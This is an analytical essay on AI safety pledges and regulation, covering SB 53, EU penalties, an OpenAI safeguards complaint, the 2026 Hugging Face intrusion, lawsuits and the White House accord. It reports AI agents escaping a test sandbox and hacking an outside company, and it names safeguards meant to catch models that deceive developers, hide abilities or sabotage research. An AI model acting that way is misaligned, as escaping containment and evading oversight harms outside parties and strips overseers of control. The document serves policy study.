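EU negotiators agreed on the European rules in December 2023, before the Seoul commitments existed, so the rules can't be a reaction to broken pledges. The American state laws came later and grew stricter while companies were publishing reports late and weakening their frameworks. That is roughly the opposite of what the critics feared and resembles the move from Helsinki to Stockholm.

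The American penalties are small. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation. Even a company just over the $500 million revenue mark takes in more than that in a day. If keeping to its framework would delay an important model by several weeks, a company that cared only about money would pay the fine. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $10 billion in revenue would risk a fine of up to $300 million. But the European Commission gained this power only in August 2026, and EU cases against technology companies usually take years, so it is too early to judge how strictly the Commission will use it.

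Making frameworks binding could also lead companies to promise less in them, just as the orchestras switched to easier pieces. Downs and colleagues would expect this. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training. It gave other reasons and might well have dropped the promise anyway, but a promise to stop training is riskier to publish when the attorney general can sue over it.

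### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for hacking under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had skipped safeguards the framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages research inside the company.

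OpenAI had already responded in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026). It wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that any such model needed the safeguards before internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex could do so.

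To its credit, OpenAI published this interpretation with the model rather than after a complaint. But it could have corrected the framework before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The system card also contains admissions that weaken OpenAI's defence. OpenAI had no robust test for whether a model could work alone for long periods, so it relied on rough substitutes. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for the safeguards report. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI had more or less admitted the breach. The card also says that US government testers saw the model produce new results after tens of hours of analysis. This makes OpenAI's confidence harder to share, though it doesn't show that the model worked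 without supervision.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 since then. It is too early to call this a tolerated violation, because it is uncertain whether OpenAI broke the law and whether the state has dropped the matter. Chayes and Chayes would probably attribute the problem to unclear text and ask for a clearer version, which OpenAI has promised to write.

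### From Hugging Face to court

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, according to California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI learned that it was responsible only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

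In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), Johnston connected the attack to the February complaint. OpenAI had said that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't work alone for long, but the models that attacked Hugging Face clearly could, so he asked where the safeguards were now. Under the framework, OpenAI must also halt development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified suitable safeguards. Several experts thought the models had reached that level, though Johnston noted that the vague definition left room for doubt. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about this.

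Reading the February complaint as a warning about OpenAI's internal safeguards would have been correct, which supports the signal version. The license version has much less support, since it requires California's silence to have made OpenAI more careless, and OpenAI couldn't know in the spring whether the state was investigating it. According to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, adds that company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing. That looks more like competitive pressure than a lesson learned from lenient regulators.

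SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that companies have to report only incidents that kill or injure somebody or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily, a few days after Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems.

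Attorneys general then turned to other powers. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and others complained in a joint letter that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its isolated test environment was really isolated. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

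The title page of the lawsuit cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, and that the company failed to follow its own policies. No court has ruled on these allegations. If the argument succeeds, a voluntary safety promise will carry more risk than its text suggests, because a state can treat a false assurance as deception even if the promise itself has no penalty. SB 53 could still matter, since the unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws.

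Other plaintiffs have made similar arguments. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), Florida sued OpenAI in June, before the attack, alleging that it had used deceptive practices when it launched ChatGPT. In November, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under the same unfair competition law that Bonta used (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)).

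Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. Yet according to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the accusation is true, OpenAI was open about the attack when openness helped its reputation and became guarded once its disclosures could be used in court. This is what we would expect under the incentives view, and it is a reason not to read too much into voluntary disclosure.

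### The newest voluntary promises

While the states were investigating, the White House chose another pledge, which six companies signed there on 29 September 2026. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while others call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. These are almost certainly two names for one document, because the date, signers and four-part structure match. The companies promise to monitor their models' abilities and behavior, give their safety staff enough authority to stop models from hacking, submit to outside evaluation, and have an independent board committee review their progress.

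Deadlines, which the 2023 White House pledges lacked, have since been added to the accord. Reuters reported in December 2026 that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Hiring an auditor is easy for companies of this size, so meeting the first deadline will be weak evidence that a company would obey an auditor who told it to withhold a model.

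Before the signing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly argued in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers can find problems but can't change what companies do unless someone also requires companies to fix them. Secrecy is another obstacle, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken a rule they haven't read. In August the White House met leading developers about rules for frontier models, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the White House was not publishing them.

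Governments outside the United States have also kept collecting pledges. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

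The missing names do little to support the spread version, because the United States, Google and Meta had all taken part in the White House accord six weeks earlier and so were not refusing pledges in general. OpenAI and Anthropic had both weakened their promises to pause, yet six governments were still willing to sign a new text with them. The critics have a better argument in how weak the text was, since governments that expect companies to break demanding promises may stop asking for them. But texts that need agreement from many governments and companies are often weak anyway, as the Helsinki measures were.

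### Drafts of law or a way to put law off

Supporters of voluntary pledges can point out that lawmakers often turn what companies already do into law. Once several companies had published frameworks, California could require them without designing a new requirement. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and if the accord's auditors start work in 2027, there will be a year of audit experience by then. The accord also mentions future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

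Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, both called the accord "a start". In an essay on slowing frontier development, Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators access to AI companies similar to what employees have. OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require large developers to admit such evaluators.

The less charitable reading is that pledges let companies and governments appear to act while they avoid legislation, as Britain seemed to do after the Seoul summit. On the day of the accord, the US vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", which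 sounds as if he sees the accord more as a final step than a first one.

The companies' lobbying also fits this reading. In 2024 OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed SB 1047, a stronger California bill that would have required safety testing of some models before release. Newsom vetoed it, and OpenAI supported its successor, SB 53, only after he had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, noted that some of the companies asking for regulation in the summer of 2026 had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

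It is harder to show that the pledges themselves caused any delay. In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. He did not say that the companies' promises made the bill unnecessary. Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked, so there might have been no federal law even without the pledges.

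Comparing California with Washington also suggests that the pledges did not determine how governments responded. The same companies made the same promises to both, and both could see that the companies broke some of them. California passed a law and then sued, while Washington asked for more promises. The difference must come mainly from something else, and the most obvious candidate is who held office. The pledges could still have delayed action somewhat in both places.

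### Who cites the broken promises

People who complain about broken AI pledges usually want stronger rules. The 60 British lawmakers asked Google for firmer commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, reminded attorneys general of commitments they had already secured from OpenAI about the kinds of decisions that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Examples of anyone citing past breaches as a reason to sign less are much harder to find. One Google DeepMind employee, among the industry insiders who had asked Washington in July for a way to slow the race, came close. The employee still thought government was necessary after OpenAI's pause, and asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" This is the distrust that the spread version describes, but it led the employee to want a binding rule rather than give up on agreements.

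The attack on Hugging Face seems to have changed more minds than any broken pledge. In July Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that by September Wiener was arguing that Newsom should have chosen the original bill.

OpenAI changed its position too. On 21 August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, and to require companies to monitor them for serious incidents such as break-ins. Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, warned that the extra expense could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he also thought the safeguards might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI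 had made much the same argument about expense when it opposed state rules a year earlier, writing that large firms could absorb such costs while "early-stage teams often cannot".

By then OpenAI was already paying for much of this monitoring, so a law would make its rivals pay for it too. In 2025 it had had little reason to want such a law. OpenAI's request is therefore better evidence that its incentives had changed than that it had become more trustworthy, but a legislator who wants a stronger law can use its support either way.
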